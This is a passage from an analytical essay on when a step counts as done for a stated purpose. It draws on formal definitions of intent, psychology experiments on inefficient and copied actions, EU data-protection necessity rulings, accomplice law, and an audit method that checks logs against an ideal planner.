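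Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem with a philanthropist who cares equally about schools and clinics. He chooses a program that would support five schools and four clinics over one that would support two schools and five clinics. If we compare his choice with both the second program and doing nothing, he intends to support only the schools, because the second program would be better if five schools were guaranteed support either way. If we compare it only with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics.

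They therefore let the user of the definition choose a *reference set* of alternatives. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes this as an important difference from Kleiman-Weiner's earlier work, which compared an action with every alternative.

Doing nothing is often a natural choice for the reference set, but comparing an action only with doing nothing can miss a goal. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save two people and ruin a pair of nice new shoes, or save one person and keep the shoes clean. The agent saves one person. If we compare that choice only with doing nothing, we find only that the agent intended to save that person. We have to include the option of saving two people to find that the agent also intended to protect the shoes. Similarly, a hospital that compared every referral only with ordering no test would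 find that many were meant to get a diagnosis, but could easily miss that some were also meant to earn a small fee.

We can compare the action with one alternative at a time and report which one we used, so that we don't have to choose a single reference set. This also helps with the traveller. Suppose attending either event is worth 3 to him, driving to it costs 1 and flying to it costs 1.5, which gives the same totals as before. Flying to both events is worth 3.

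Driving to New York is worth 2, because he would have to miss the lecture. Guaranteeing the lecture would raise that value to 5, while guaranteeing the meeting would add nothing, because he attends it anyway. So he flew to New York *rather than driving there* for the sake of the lecture. Skipping New York and driving to Washington is also worth 2, but in this case it is guaranteeing the meeting that would raise the value. So he went to New York *rather than skipping it* for the sake of the meeting.

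The employer's auditor and the traveller can therefore both be right about the New York flight. He made the trip because of the meeting, but flew instead of driving because of the lecture. It would be reasonable for each host to pay at least the cost of driving to its own event.

### Outcomes the agent can't affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two stages. They first ask which features of the world the agent intended to affect. They then count a result as intended if the agent thought it possible and preferred it to the other possible results. For example, a surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies.

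Ward and colleagues object to the second stage. They imagine a program that recommends videos and earns more the longer people watch. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the two-stage definition, the program intends people to "watch" by falling asleep, and doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that it causes.

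To fix this, they ask in which *circumstances* the agent intends an outcome. In another of their examples, a spy sends signals to lead submarines into a minefield. If the mines are to the east, the spy intends the submarines to go east. If a signal gets lost and a submarine wanders into the mines by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that, however welcome it was. When Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome, they do so only in the smallest range of circumstances that would remove the agent's reason to act. (They also give a version that relies on observed behaviour instead of the agent's beliefs and values.)

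This version handles back-ups well. Suppose a physician makes a referral and also books a scan. If we compare this with making the referral alone, the physician books the scan to get a diagnosis in cases where the referral fails and the scan works.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then the agent's decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The main idea of the proof is that if the outcome would have been the same under the alternative, then guaranteeing it there changes nothing. We could therefore drop it from the set we started with, which means that set wasn't the smallest. So an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome they believe will be the same whatever they do. A physician who knows that the X-ray has settled the diagnosis can't be sending the record to get a diagnosis.

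A person can also want an outcome and cause it without intending to. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and gets so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't think the pedestrian was his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running the pedestrian over.

The theorem is stated in terms of actual causes, but the proof shows that the agent must meet a stronger condition and believe the decision makes a *difference*. Halpern and Pearl's account allows for parts of causes that make no difference by themselves. In the earlier example, a measure needs three votes and gets four. If D is certain that the other three will vote for it, D can still regard their own vote as one of those that pass the measure. But D knows that it will pass either way, so by the definition D doesn't intend to get it passed.

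Ward and colleagues could reply that voters are seldom certain what the others will do. A small chance that somebody will stay at home is enough to satisfy their definition, since an agent can intend an unlikely outcome. This reply covers most real votes, but not D's, because D has no doubt about the other three. We could insist that D is voting only to show support. But if D is also voting to get the measure passed, the definition is too strict, because it requires D's vote to make a difference to the result when contributing to the result would be enough.

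## How do people judge steps that look unnecessary?

So far we have tested accounts of purpose against our own judgments, such as that a referral can be for a diagnosis even if it doesn't lead to one. Tschantz and colleagues surveyed members of the public about a similar case. Psychologists have also studied how infants, children and adults interpret movements that an agent didn't need to make.

### The hospital survey

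Tschantz and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, to apply a hospital policy. Under the policy, staff may share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for that patient's treatment. In each of four scenarios, a case worker makes a plan that includes sharing a record with a specialist. The plan's sole goal is either to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and the specialist either succeeds or fails in treating the patient.

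For each of the four scenarios, every participant first answered two factual questions, about whether the goal was treatment and whether the treatment succeeded. They then said whether the case worker shared the record for the purpose of treatment, and whether the case worker obeyed the policy. Tschantz and colleagues excluded 20 of the 207 people who completed the survey because they got more than one of the eight factual questions wrong, which left 187.

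| Goal of the plan | Treatment | Did the worker share the record for treatment? | Did the worker obey the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To treat the patient | Succeeded | 99% yes, 0% no | 97% yes, 2% no |
| To treat the patient | Failed | 98% yes, 2% no | 95% yes, 4% no |
| To cut costs | Succeeded | 23% yes, 74% no | 24% yes, 71% no |
| To cut costs | Failed | 20% yes, 74% no | 17% yes, 79% no |

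(The remaining participants answered "I don't know".)

Most people answered yes in the second row and no in the third. We would expect this if what matters is whether the agent acted as part of a plan for furthering the purpose. If an action were for a purpose whenever it furthered that purpose, they should have given the opposite answers. Success made no statistically significant difference to whether people thought the worker shared the record for treatment. It made a small difference to whether they thought the worker obeyed the policy, but only when the goal was to cut costs.

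About a fifth of the participants still said that a worker who only wanted to cut costs shared the record for treatment. Some explained that a worker planning for treatment would have done the same thing. In a pilot study with ten people, one participant said the worker shared the record for treatment in all four scenarios, because just giving records to specialists wouldn't reduce a hospital's costs. Another thought that the cost-cutting worker didn't share the record for treatment but still obeyed the policy, because the specialist would try to treat the patient.

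Careless reading doesn't explain most of these answers. When the worker wanted to cut costs and the treatment succeeded, 43 people said the worker shared the record for treatment, but only 12 said treatment was the goal of the plan. So at least 30 people thought the worker shared the record for treatment while accepting that the plan had a different goal.

I think they have a point. It's unclear from the scenario how sharing the record would save money. Perhaps the hospital saves money because the specialist treats the patient instead. In that case the worker shares the record to get the patient treated, and gets the patient treated to cut costs, much as Anscombe's man fills the cistern to poison the people in the house. Treatment would then be one of the worker's goals in sharing the record, though not the final one.

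Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning plans in the scenarios may have led participants to think about purposes in terms of plans. The order of the questions probably made this worse, because participants had to say whether the plan's goal was treatment before saying whether the worker shared the record for treatment. Tschantz and colleagues also warn that paid participants may give the answers they think the researchers want, and that people might judge differently if they had to enforce the policy or live under it.

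None of the scenarios varied whether sharing the record was redundant, which is the main gap for our purposes. Participants never learned whether the hospital could have treated the patient without the specialist. The survey supports judging purposes by plans rather than by success, which fits the philosophical case for looking at the agent's perspective. But it doesn't test the other half of Tschantz and colleagues' account, which excludes redundant steps. To test that, we could describe two physicians who each refer a patient whose X-ray clearly shows the diagnosis, one who overlooks what it shows and one who sees it. I expect most people would say that only the physician who overlooked it made the referral for a diagnosis.

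### Jumping over nothing

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at an event, and usually take longer looking as a sign that they didn't expect it. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). They repeatedly showed infants an animation of a ball jumping over a barrier to reach another ball, then removed the barrier. The ball then either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was familiar and the straight path was new.

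So the infants seem to have expected the ball to reach the other ball in whatever way the situation allowed, without unnecessary effort, rather than simply to repeat its movement. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of this research, reports the same result for infants of nine months. It also describes an experiment in which infants aged six to eight months saw an arm reach for an object. The arm either moved other objects that weren't in the way or bent around an obstacle as no human arm could. The infants looked longer at the arm that moved the other objects, so they apparently found an unnecessary action more surprising than an impossible one.

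Even younger infants show some of this sensitivity. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* (2011) measured how infants' pupils widened as they watched odd feeding actions, such as someone bringing food to the back of a hand. Four-month-olds reacted only if the scene included a barrier, but six-month-olds in earlier work had reacted without one. The results don't show whether infants are born expecting efficiency or learn to expect it by watching people.

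More recently, *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) tested 24 infants of 12 months. One character removed an obstacle that was blocking another character's path to an object. The second character then either went straight to the object or took a detour that it no longer needed. The infants looked longer at the detour, with a Bayes factor of about 324, which means that the data were 324 times as likely if infants look longer at detours as they would be if infants don't. (This was a control experiment. In the main one, the researchers found no support for the idea that infants understand helping as making things easier for someone.)

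These infants need not be thinking about what the agent believes or wants. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates this with the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a desire. The paper argues that infants begin with the first kind of explanation and later build on it to explain actions by mental states.

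The theory behind these experiments claims that infants treat a result as the goal only if the action was an efficient way of reaching it. Surprise at a needless jump isn't enough to show this, because a surprised infant might still think that the ball jumped in order to reach the other ball. According to the review, some studies of infants aged 7 to 12 months suggest that inefficient actions prevent them from seeing a goal.

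This would be too strict as an account of what actions are for, for the same reason that requiring the best available strategy was too strict. A tourist who takes a needlessly long route to the station is still walking to the station. It makes more sense as a way of guessing a stranger's goal. If we see someone pass two turnings that lead straight to the station, we have some reason to think they are going somewhere else.

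### When the movement becomes the goal

When adults see no other goal for an agent's movements, they often conclude that the agent moved just for the sake of moving. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed 128 adults an animated character called Tim, who jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped again, and slid to the other side and back. For 26 of them, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, so that Tim seemed to be sorting the balls. All 26 said that he intended to sort them. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. About half said that he just intended to move in that way, and about a third suggested an external goal, such as reaching for something.

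People who thought the movement was the goal also used this idea to predict what Tim would do next. About 84% of them expected him to continue the pattern. Among people who saw the same empty space but thought Tim had an external goal, 58% expected this, which is close to chance.

In a second experiment, Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path. None of the 30 people who saw this said that he intended to move that way, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself. To test whether people describe a movement when they can't think of anything else to write, Schachner and Carey also asked what Tim was keeping secret, which nobody could know. Only 3 of 60 people mentioned his movements.

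Their third experiment is the most relevant to redundant steps. Tim held a star, and there was a box with a star on it. Of the 30 people who saw him jump only towards the box, 28 gave an external goal, typically putting the star in the box, and none said that jumping was the goal. Four other groups of 30 also saw him jump away from the box at least once, and between 33% and 43% of each group said that jumping was the goal. Adding more jumps back and forth made no significant difference.

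However, between 40% and 53% of the people in those four groups still gave Tim an external goal. Some thought that he meant to put the star in the box but was hesitating, and others that he was teasing the box or showing off his star. So "he just wanted to jump" is one of several ways people may explain an inefficient movement. Schachner and Carey suggest that people use it as a last resort because it predicts so little. An agent who just wants to move a certain way could make any movement at all, whereas few movements fit the goal of putting a star in a box.

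The hospital's auditor reasons in a similar way. If a referral did nothing for the diagnosis, the auditor looks for another purpose it might have had, and soon finds the fee. But the participants who thought Tim was hesitating show another possibility, that an agent can have the obvious goal and pursue it badly.

Schachner and Carey asked about Tim's intention as a whole, not about each jump. So we don't know whether the people who thought he wanted to put the star in the box would have said that he jumped *away* from it for that reason, which is closer to our question.

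### Lighting a lamp with your head

A famous experiment from 2002 seemed to show that infants also ask why an agent used one means rather than another. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment and its successors. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and lit a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants could see that her hands were free. For the others, she pretended to be cold and used her hands to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands tried to light the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen the blanket. All of the infants also used their hands.

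Gergely and his colleagues called this *rational imitation*. We can restate their explanation by asking why the adult used her head rather than a hand. Her aim of lighting the lamp explains why she pressed it, but not why she used her head. If she was holding a blanket, her hands were occupied, and an infant with free hands has no reason to copy her. If her hands were free, nothing in the scene explains why she used her head, so the infants may have concluded that doing so was part of what she meant to do.

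Other researchers have replicated the difference, but some explain it without assuming that infants reason about means. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) first repeated the original result. Ten of 14 infants used their heads after watching an adult whose hands were free, compared with 4 of 14 when a blanket occupied her hands. The researchers suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants. When they let another group get used to it beforehand, 11 of 15 used their heads, although the adult's hands were just as occupied. If the infants had been reasoning that the blanket forced the adult to use her head, getting used to it shouldn't have mattered.

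Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on posture. Infants usually put their hands on the table for support when they lean forward, so they may find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are on the table too. In one condition, the adult's hands were on the table but occupied with holding a ball under each. The infants copied her often, as they did when her hands were free. In a later experiment, the researchers mounted the lamp so that infants could reach it without supporting themselves, and the difference between free and occupied hands disappeared. In another paper, they argued that imitation depends both on similar posture and on whether the action has an effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that that paper's results can be explained in other ways.

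In two studies with a total of 63 children, Heimann and colleagues found that covering the adult's hands made no significant difference to whether children copied the adult in using their heads. The children averaged 16.6 months in the laboratory study and 13.3 months in the other, which took place at home or in day care. After a delay, about half of the children in the laboratory and 42% of the others used their heads, compared with about 5% of children who hadn't seen anyone do it.

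This failure to replicate is inconclusive. The adult gave no sign of being cold, so the children may not have understood why she had covered her hands. Only ten children in the laboratory study saw her hands uncovered, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the experiment is weak evidence that infants judge means by whether the agent had an alternative. There is much better evidence that they expect efficient movement.

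### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children copy steps even when they can see that the steps do nothing. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) had a person show young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a tool, including some actions that didn't help. When the box was opaque, both groups often copied everything. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless actions, but the children kept them in.

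Suppose an adult taps a box before opening it to get a toy, and a child then does the same, even though the tap is unnecessary. Psychologists call this *overimitation*. It seems to conflict with the infant studies, since a child who expects people to avoid useless steps might also be expected to avoid them. But several explanations of why children copy disagree about what the child is trying to do.

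| Explanation | Why the child taps the box | Is the child's tap for getting the toy? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken causal belief | The child thinks that tapping helps to open it | Yes |
| Social norm | The child thinks that people *ought* to tap it | No, it is for doing the task properly |
| Affiliation | The child wants to be like the adult or get on with them | No, it is for the relationship |
| Ritual | The child sees tapping as a convention, partly because it changes nothing | No, it is for following the convention |
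| Movement as a goal | The child thinks that the adult meant to tap as well as to get the toy, and copies both goals | No, it is for its own sake |

*The hidden structure of overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007) defends the first explanation. The researchers trained children aged three to five to spot useless steps, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children still copied useless steps with unfamiliar objects, even when told to copy only the necessary ones. Lyons and colleagues conclude that when children watch an adult act deliberately on an object, they automatically treat the adult's actions as part of how the object works. If so, the child taps the box in order to get the toy, like the cook who sifts flour because the recipe says to.

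A milder version of this explanation doesn't require children to be firmly mistaken. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the suggestion that children at first assume every step is somehow relevant, copy them all, and leave some out later. This is a sensible way to approach an unfamiliar box, because a tap takes almost no effort and might matter.

But children also copy steps that they think are silly. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects so that the children could easily see what each action did. 62% of the children copied at least one unnecessary action, and older children did so more often. Afterwards, children who had copied an action rated it as more irrational than those who hadn't. Mistaken causal beliefs can't easily explain the copying, since a child who thought the action was useful should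 have rated it as more sensible.

The social explanations fit these ratings better, but they do not easily explain an experiment at Edinburgh Zoo. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues disguised a puzzle box as a zoo exhibit. As visitors approached, a member of the research team posing as another visitor opened the box using both useful and useless actions. Nobody taught or pressured the visitors, but most children and most adults copied every useless action. They can hardly have been trying to please a stranger who had shown no interest in them. They may have believed this was the proper way to use the exhibit, or they may just have been cautious.

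Children may copy unnecessary steps for both practical and social reasons. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), one adult got a marble out of a box inefficiently, and another later did it efficiently. One of them had behaved kindly and the other hadn't. After each demonstration, the adult told the children they could do it however they liked, then left the room while they had a turn. At first, the children were equally likely to copy the adult whether or not the adult had been kind. Once they knew more than one way to get the marble, they preferred the kind adult's way. This suggests that children first copy a method because it is the only one they have seen, and that social motives matter more when they have a choice.

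In *The role of context in "overimitation"*, March, Rigby Dames and colleagues tested Schachner and Carey's explanation that the movement itself can be the goal. Thirty children aged two to five saw tasks, such as an experimenter hopping coins across a table, in two forms: with an obvious result, such as slotting the coins into a box, and without one. On a scale from 0 to 2, the children's average score for copying the style of movement was 0.87 when there was an obvious result and 1.53 when there wasn't.

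A second experiment, with 58 children, tested something closer to a redundant step. The coins always ended up in the box, but on the way the experimenter hopped them either to plates of matching colours or to unmarked spots on the table. The detour to the plates sorted the coins, but the one to the unmarked spots achieved nothing. The children copied the style more faithfully when the detour was pointless, averaging 1.42 compared with 0.93. The effect also appeared in tasks that involved only body movements, so the plates can't have caused it merely by distracting the children.

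These results favour the idea that children treat an otherwise pointless movement as something the adult meant to do. They don't rule out a norm, since a child may think the adult meant to hop the coins because that is how one does this task. According to Schachner and Carey, defenders of the ritual explanation, which is similar, propose that people pay special attention to exact movements when an action leaves everything as it was. But in the experiment with the star, four groups of adults saw Tim jump away from the box, and those who saw him finish where he had started were no more likely to say that jumping was the goal than those who saw him finish nearer the box. Inefficiency therefore seems to matter more than whether anything has changed, at least for adults' judgments.

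How much children copy may also depend on where they grow up. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reviews several studies in which San and Aboriginal Australian children copied useless steps as often as children in Brisbane did. Another study found that Aka children, who grow up among hunter-gatherers in Central Africa, copied such steps much less often than children from neighbouring Ngandu farming families. Everyone in that study was still more likely to perform the useless steps than to leave them out.

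## When does the law ask for necessity, and when for contribution?

The policy in the hospital survey allowed staff to share records only for treatment. It didn't matter whether the hospital could have treated the patient without sharing them. It would matter under European data protection law, because companies may usually do only what is *necessary* for a permitted purpose. But under the criminal law on accomplices, people can be guilty of helping with a crime that would have happened without them.

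### For a purpose, and necessary for it

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets separate conditions for purpose and necessity. Its *purpose limitation* principle requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to later use the data in a way that conflicts with those purposes. Its *data minimisation* principle also requires the data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purposes.

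Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, in *On Purpose and by Necessity*, illustrate the rules with an online shop that asks customers for their addresses when they register. The shop can't deliver a parcel without an address, so the address is necessary for delivery. But if the shop uses it to send out advertisements, that use isn't for delivery. Now suppose the shop also asks for dates of birth, so that couriers can check they are handing each parcel to the right person. That use is for delivery, but it isn't necessary if an order number would do just as well. (Basin and colleagues point out that the shop's program code would not settle either question.)

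### What the Court of Justice means by "necessary"

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, explained the second condition in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Meta collected data about Facebook users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linked the data to their Facebook accounts. The German competition authority had found that the users had not validly consented. Without consent, Meta needed one of the GDPR's five other legal grounds, each of which requires the processing to be necessary for something.

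One of the grounds is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the user. The CJEU held that such processing must be "objectively indispensable for a purpose that is integral to the contractual obligation". The company has to show that it couldn't achieve the main aim of the contract without the processing, and that there are "no workable, less intrusive alternatives". It isn't enough that the processing is useful or that the contract mentions it.

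On this test, personalised content didn't appear to be necessary. The CJEU accepted that users benefit from seeing posts that match their interests, but thought that Meta could offer an equivalent social network without personalisation. Combining data from Meta's different services didn't appear necessary either, since people can use Facebook without using the others. (The CJEU was giving guidance, and left the final decision to the German court.)

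Whether something is indispensable depends on how we describe the goal. If Facebook's purpose were to show people posts that match their interests, personalisation would be indispensable. So a company, like the physician under suspicion, has a motive to describe a more demanding goal. The CJEU limits this by considering only purposes that are integral to what the user signed up for. It also assesses necessity separately for each service in a contract if the company could provide them independently, so a company can't make its data collection necessary just by bundling services.

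Legal necessity differs from necessity in our sense, because the CJEU considers only alternatives that are workable and *less intrusive*. Where a company relies on its legitimate interests instead of a contract, the alternative must also work "just as effectively". Suppose a bank can check a customer's identity from a passport or an identity card, and both reveal the same information. Neither document is necessary in our sense, because the bank could use the other. But neither has a less intrusive alternative, so the bank could argue that using either is lawful.

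The requirement that the contract's main aim be unachievable without the processing seems to exclude each document, because the bank could use the other. Taken literally, it would leave the bank with no lawful way to check anyone's identity under this ground. It makes more sense to say that the bank must use one of the documents but may choose which. Saying that "one or the other was necessary" didn't help to explain what a particular step was for, but it works here because the legal question is whether the bank could have intruded less.

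Processing personal data can be unlawful even when it is necessary for a legitimate interest. Meta also relied on its interest in personalised advertising, which pays for Facebook. The CJEU accepted that marketing can be a legitimate interest, but held that users' rights outweighed it, because users of a free social network can't reasonably expect such advertising without their consent. That conclusion didn't depend on whether Meta could have advertised as effectively with less data.

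### A railway that asked for customers' titles

The CJEU applied the same test in *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2025). The French railway company SNCF Connect made customers tick "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets online. Mousse, an association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which decided that SNCF Connect needed the titles to perform its contracts and that addressing customers by title was normal practice.

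SNCF Connect used the titles to address customers politely, and the CJEU accepted that this could serve the contract. A railway has to send customers their tickets and tell them about changes to their journeys, and courtesy may be part of that. But the company could use greetings that don't depend on gender, which the court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport*, calls "a workable and less intrusive solution". The company apparently used such greetings already, and ticking the wrong box would not have affected a customer's journey.

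At the hearing, SNCF Connect said it also needed customers' titles for the same-gender carriages on its night trains and to assist some disabled passengers. The CJEU held that this couldn't justify asking everyone, because the company could have asked only the customers who wanted those services. So a company can't defend collecting a day passenger's title by saying that titles are the kind of information it sometimes needs. This is stricter than Larry Wright's account of purpose, under which an action can be for a goal because actions of its kind tend to bring the goal about.

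SNCF Connect and the French government also argued that the court should consider social conventions. The CJEU replied that the GDPR doesn't list conventions as a ground for necessity, and that neutral greetings would respect them anyway. A convention can explain what a step is for, as with the cook who sifted flour because it was in the recipe, but it doesn't show that the step is necessary.

Some processing passes the test. The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* reports a ruling from that month on a German company that had logged in to a former employee's private eBay account to find evidence that she had sold its goods. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't prevent a national court from using such evidence, even if the company obtained it unlawfully, partly because no other measure seemed able to secure a fair trial as effectively.

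In another case that month, the Bulgarian interior ministry had kept a note in a police officer's personnel file that he was a suspect in a suspended investigation. The CJEU first considered the ministry's purpose. The GDPR applied because the ministry was keeping the note to manage its staff, whereas a different law would have applied if it had been keeping the note to investigate the officer. The court then asked whether keeping the note was necessary to comply with a legal obligation. It held that it could be, but that the officer could have the note erased once the ministry had kept it for longer than the obligation required. Keeping the note could therefore stop being necessary even if the purpose stayed the same.

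We can apply this to the either-or version of the physician's case, leaving aside the GDPR's additional rules on health data. The referral is for a diagnosis. It sends the patient's record to another organisation, while a scan at the hospital doesn't. If the scan would work just as well, the referral isn't necessary. If the scan would find the problem less often, the hospital can argue that the referral is necessary.

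### Help that the crime didn't need

In *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge* (1894), the Supreme Court of Alabama removed Judge John Tally from office for his part in a murder. Four men named Skelton were chasing Robert Ross, intending to kill him. Ross was heading for the town of Stevenson, and a relative of his sent a telegram there to warn him. Tally, who had been watching the telegraph office in Scottsboro to stop anyone from warning Ross, sent his own telegram to Huddleston, a friend in Stevenson who had to deliver the warning. It read: "Do not let party warned get away. Say nothing." Huddleston saw Ross's carriage approaching but didn't tell him, and the Skeltons shot Ross dead.

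Ross might well have died even if Huddleston had warned him. The court held that this didn't matter. Help is enough if it makes the crime easier, or if it deprives the victim of "a single chance of life", even one that he would probably not have taken. A warning would have told Ross to expect four attackers. Instead, he took cover from three of them, and the fourth came up behind him and killed him. The court saw no need to decide whether Ross would otherwise have escaped. (It therefore required less than the NESS test does, since help can make a killing easier without being needed for any sufficient set of conditions.)

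But the help has to contribute something. Tally's watch at the telegraph office was not enough by itself to make him an accomplice. The Skeltons didn't know about it, so it couldn't have encouraged them, and it gave them no practical help. The court compared this with an earlier case in which a man came across a mob attacking a prisoner and said "kill him". Although he wanted the prisoner dead, he would be guilty of aiding the attack only if he was speaking to the mob or someone in it heard him.

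The one judge who dissented in Tally's case doubted that Tally had meant to help with a murder. He also doubted that Huddleston would have delivered the warning before the shooting began, even if Tally had sent no telegram. This second doubt is about whether the telegram contributed anything, so a judge could share it and still agree that an accomplice's help need not be necessary.

The US Supreme Court discussed how much help makes someone guilty of aiding a crime in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Justus Rosemond and two others went to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and then either Rosemond or another of the sellers fired a gun. Prosecutors charged Rosemond with using a gun in a drug crime or, if he wasn't the one who fired, with aiding that offence. His conviction on that charge added ten years to his sentence.

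Rosemond argued that, if he wasn't the one who fired, he had helped only with the drug deal, not with the gun. The Supreme Court answered that helping with either part was enough. It summarized the traditional rule as "every little bit helps", and added that courts had never treated the importance of an accomplice's help as relevant.

The rule on intent is much more demanding. An accomplice can be guilty after helping with just part of a crime, but only if they intended the whole crime. Rosemond therefore had to know about the gun early enough to walk away. The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the Supreme Court sent the case back.

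"Intent" is broader here than acting in order to bring something about. Rosemond's lawyers imagined a getaway driver who spends the journey begging an accomplice to leave the gun behind. By Duff's test, using the gun isn't one of the driver's goals, because the driver would still have considered the robbery a success if the gun had stayed in the car. The Supreme Court still counted the driver as intending an armed robbery because the driver knowingly took part in one, whether "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding".

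### Why the standards differ

The GDPR protects people from intrusion, and alternatives are relevant because they show whether a company could have avoided it. A contribution standard would protect people very little, since almost any piece of information is useful for something. Under that standard, SNCF Connect could have kept its compulsory question about customers' titles, because a title contributes to a polite greeting.

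Accomplice law holds people responsible for joining in a crime. Under a necessity standard, Tally could have escaped responsibility by showing that the Skeltons would have killed Ross anyway. If four people helped with a crime that needed only three, none of them would be an accomplice, so gangs could protect their members by recruiting extra helpers.

But contribution alone would make too many people accomplices. The telegraph operator who transmitted Tally's message also contributed to Ross's death, yet he was not an accomplice unless he meant to help the Skeltons.

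The GDPR's necessity test limits a permission, while the rule on accomplices extends a prohibition. In both cases, lawmakers and judges have chosen the standard that is harder on the person who acted. This pattern doesn't depend on the branch of law. Criminal law also has permissions, such as self-defence, which usually applies only if the force used was necessary. The GDPR also has prohibitions. It generally bans processing data that reveal, for example, a person's health or political opinions. The CJEU held in Meta's case that this ban applies whatever the company's purpose, so a company can break it without trying to find out such things.

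### What the rules show about "for"

The GDPR's wording is some evidence against the view that a step counts as being for a goal only if it is necessary for that goal. The GDPR requires data to be limited to what is necessary for "the purposes for which they are processed". This requirement would add nothing if processing data for a purpose already implied that the purpose needed them. In the Mousse case, the judges said that SNCF Connect used customers' titles for a purpose that didn't require them.

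This evidence is limited because lawmakers sometimes repeat themselves for emphasis, and courts give ordinary words special meanings. Examples are "necessary" in the GDPR and "intent" in Rosemond.

The law on accomplices doesn't show that contribution is what makes a step *for* a goal, either. The court found that Tally stood watch at the telegraph office in order to help the Skeltons kill Ross, and that his watch gave them no help. Those findings would contradict each other if a step had to contribute to a goal to be for it.

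So a patient who shows that the hospital could have used a scan may have shown that the referral was unlawful, but not that the physician lied about its purpose.

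## How can an observer tell which steps were for the stated reason?

To show that the physician lied, the hospital's auditor needs evidence about why the physician sent off the patient's record, but usually has only a log of what the physician did and what the tests found. Tschantz and colleagues designed a way to audit such logs by comparing what the physician did with everything that someone planning only for treatment might have done.

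### Comparing the log with a perfect planner

The auditor starts with the kind of planning model we used earlier to identify redundant steps. A program uses this model to work out what an imaginary physician would do if they cared only about treatment, planned perfectly and took no idle steps. The physician may have several possible courses of action, since two tests can be equally good and any test can fail.

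If no course of events that the imaginary physician might produce would have left the log the auditor has, the real physician wasn't planning only for treatment.

The program doesn't have to list every member of T. If the log is complete, it can go through the steps one at a time and look for any of these faults:

- The step was impossible, or the physician did something different in exactly the same situation.
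- Another action would have been worth more for treatment.
- The step was worth nothing for treatment, so the physician could have stopped instead.

(The version that Tschantz and colleagues programmed only approximates these values. It therefore never catches a step whose sole fault is that it was worth exactly nothing.)

Tschantz and colleagues apply the method to two logs. In both, the physician takes an X-ray, sends the record to the private practice and then makes a diagnosis. In one log, the X-ray was clear. With our earlier numbers, diagnosing at once was worth 12 and referring first 10.8. No member of T includes this referral, so they conclude that the physician broke the rule against sharing records except for treatment.

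In the other log, the X-ray was unclear, so the referral was the best choice for treatment. This log fits the physician's stated reason. But a physician who wanted the fee could have made the same referral, and would have what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

If a log leaves out what the X-ray showed, L contains both courses of events. The auditor can't conclude anything because one of them belongs to T, so poor notes make a physician harder to catch.

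### Why a log can refute a reason but rarely confirm it

An auditor can refute a stated reason by showing from the log that nobody planning for that goal would have acted that way. To confirm the reason, the auditor must rule out every other goal that could have led to the same steps, and at least one such goal nearly always exists. Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove that someone obeyed a rule about purpose. They don't think this matters much, because a physician whose conduct fits the rule is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons.

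They also say that the physician's whole strategy, and not just the log, could be the best one for profit as well as for treatment. On their own numbers, this is a mistake. They suppose that a referral earns the physician 9 whether or not the X-ray is clear. A physician who cared only about profit would therefore refer patients with clear X-rays too, while one who cared only about treatment never would. Since 90% of X-rays in the model are clear, these physicians would handle most of their patients differently. So an auditor who can't settle one case may be able to settle it by looking at the physician's other patients. (This wouldn't expose a physician who gives up most of the fees in order to look honest.)

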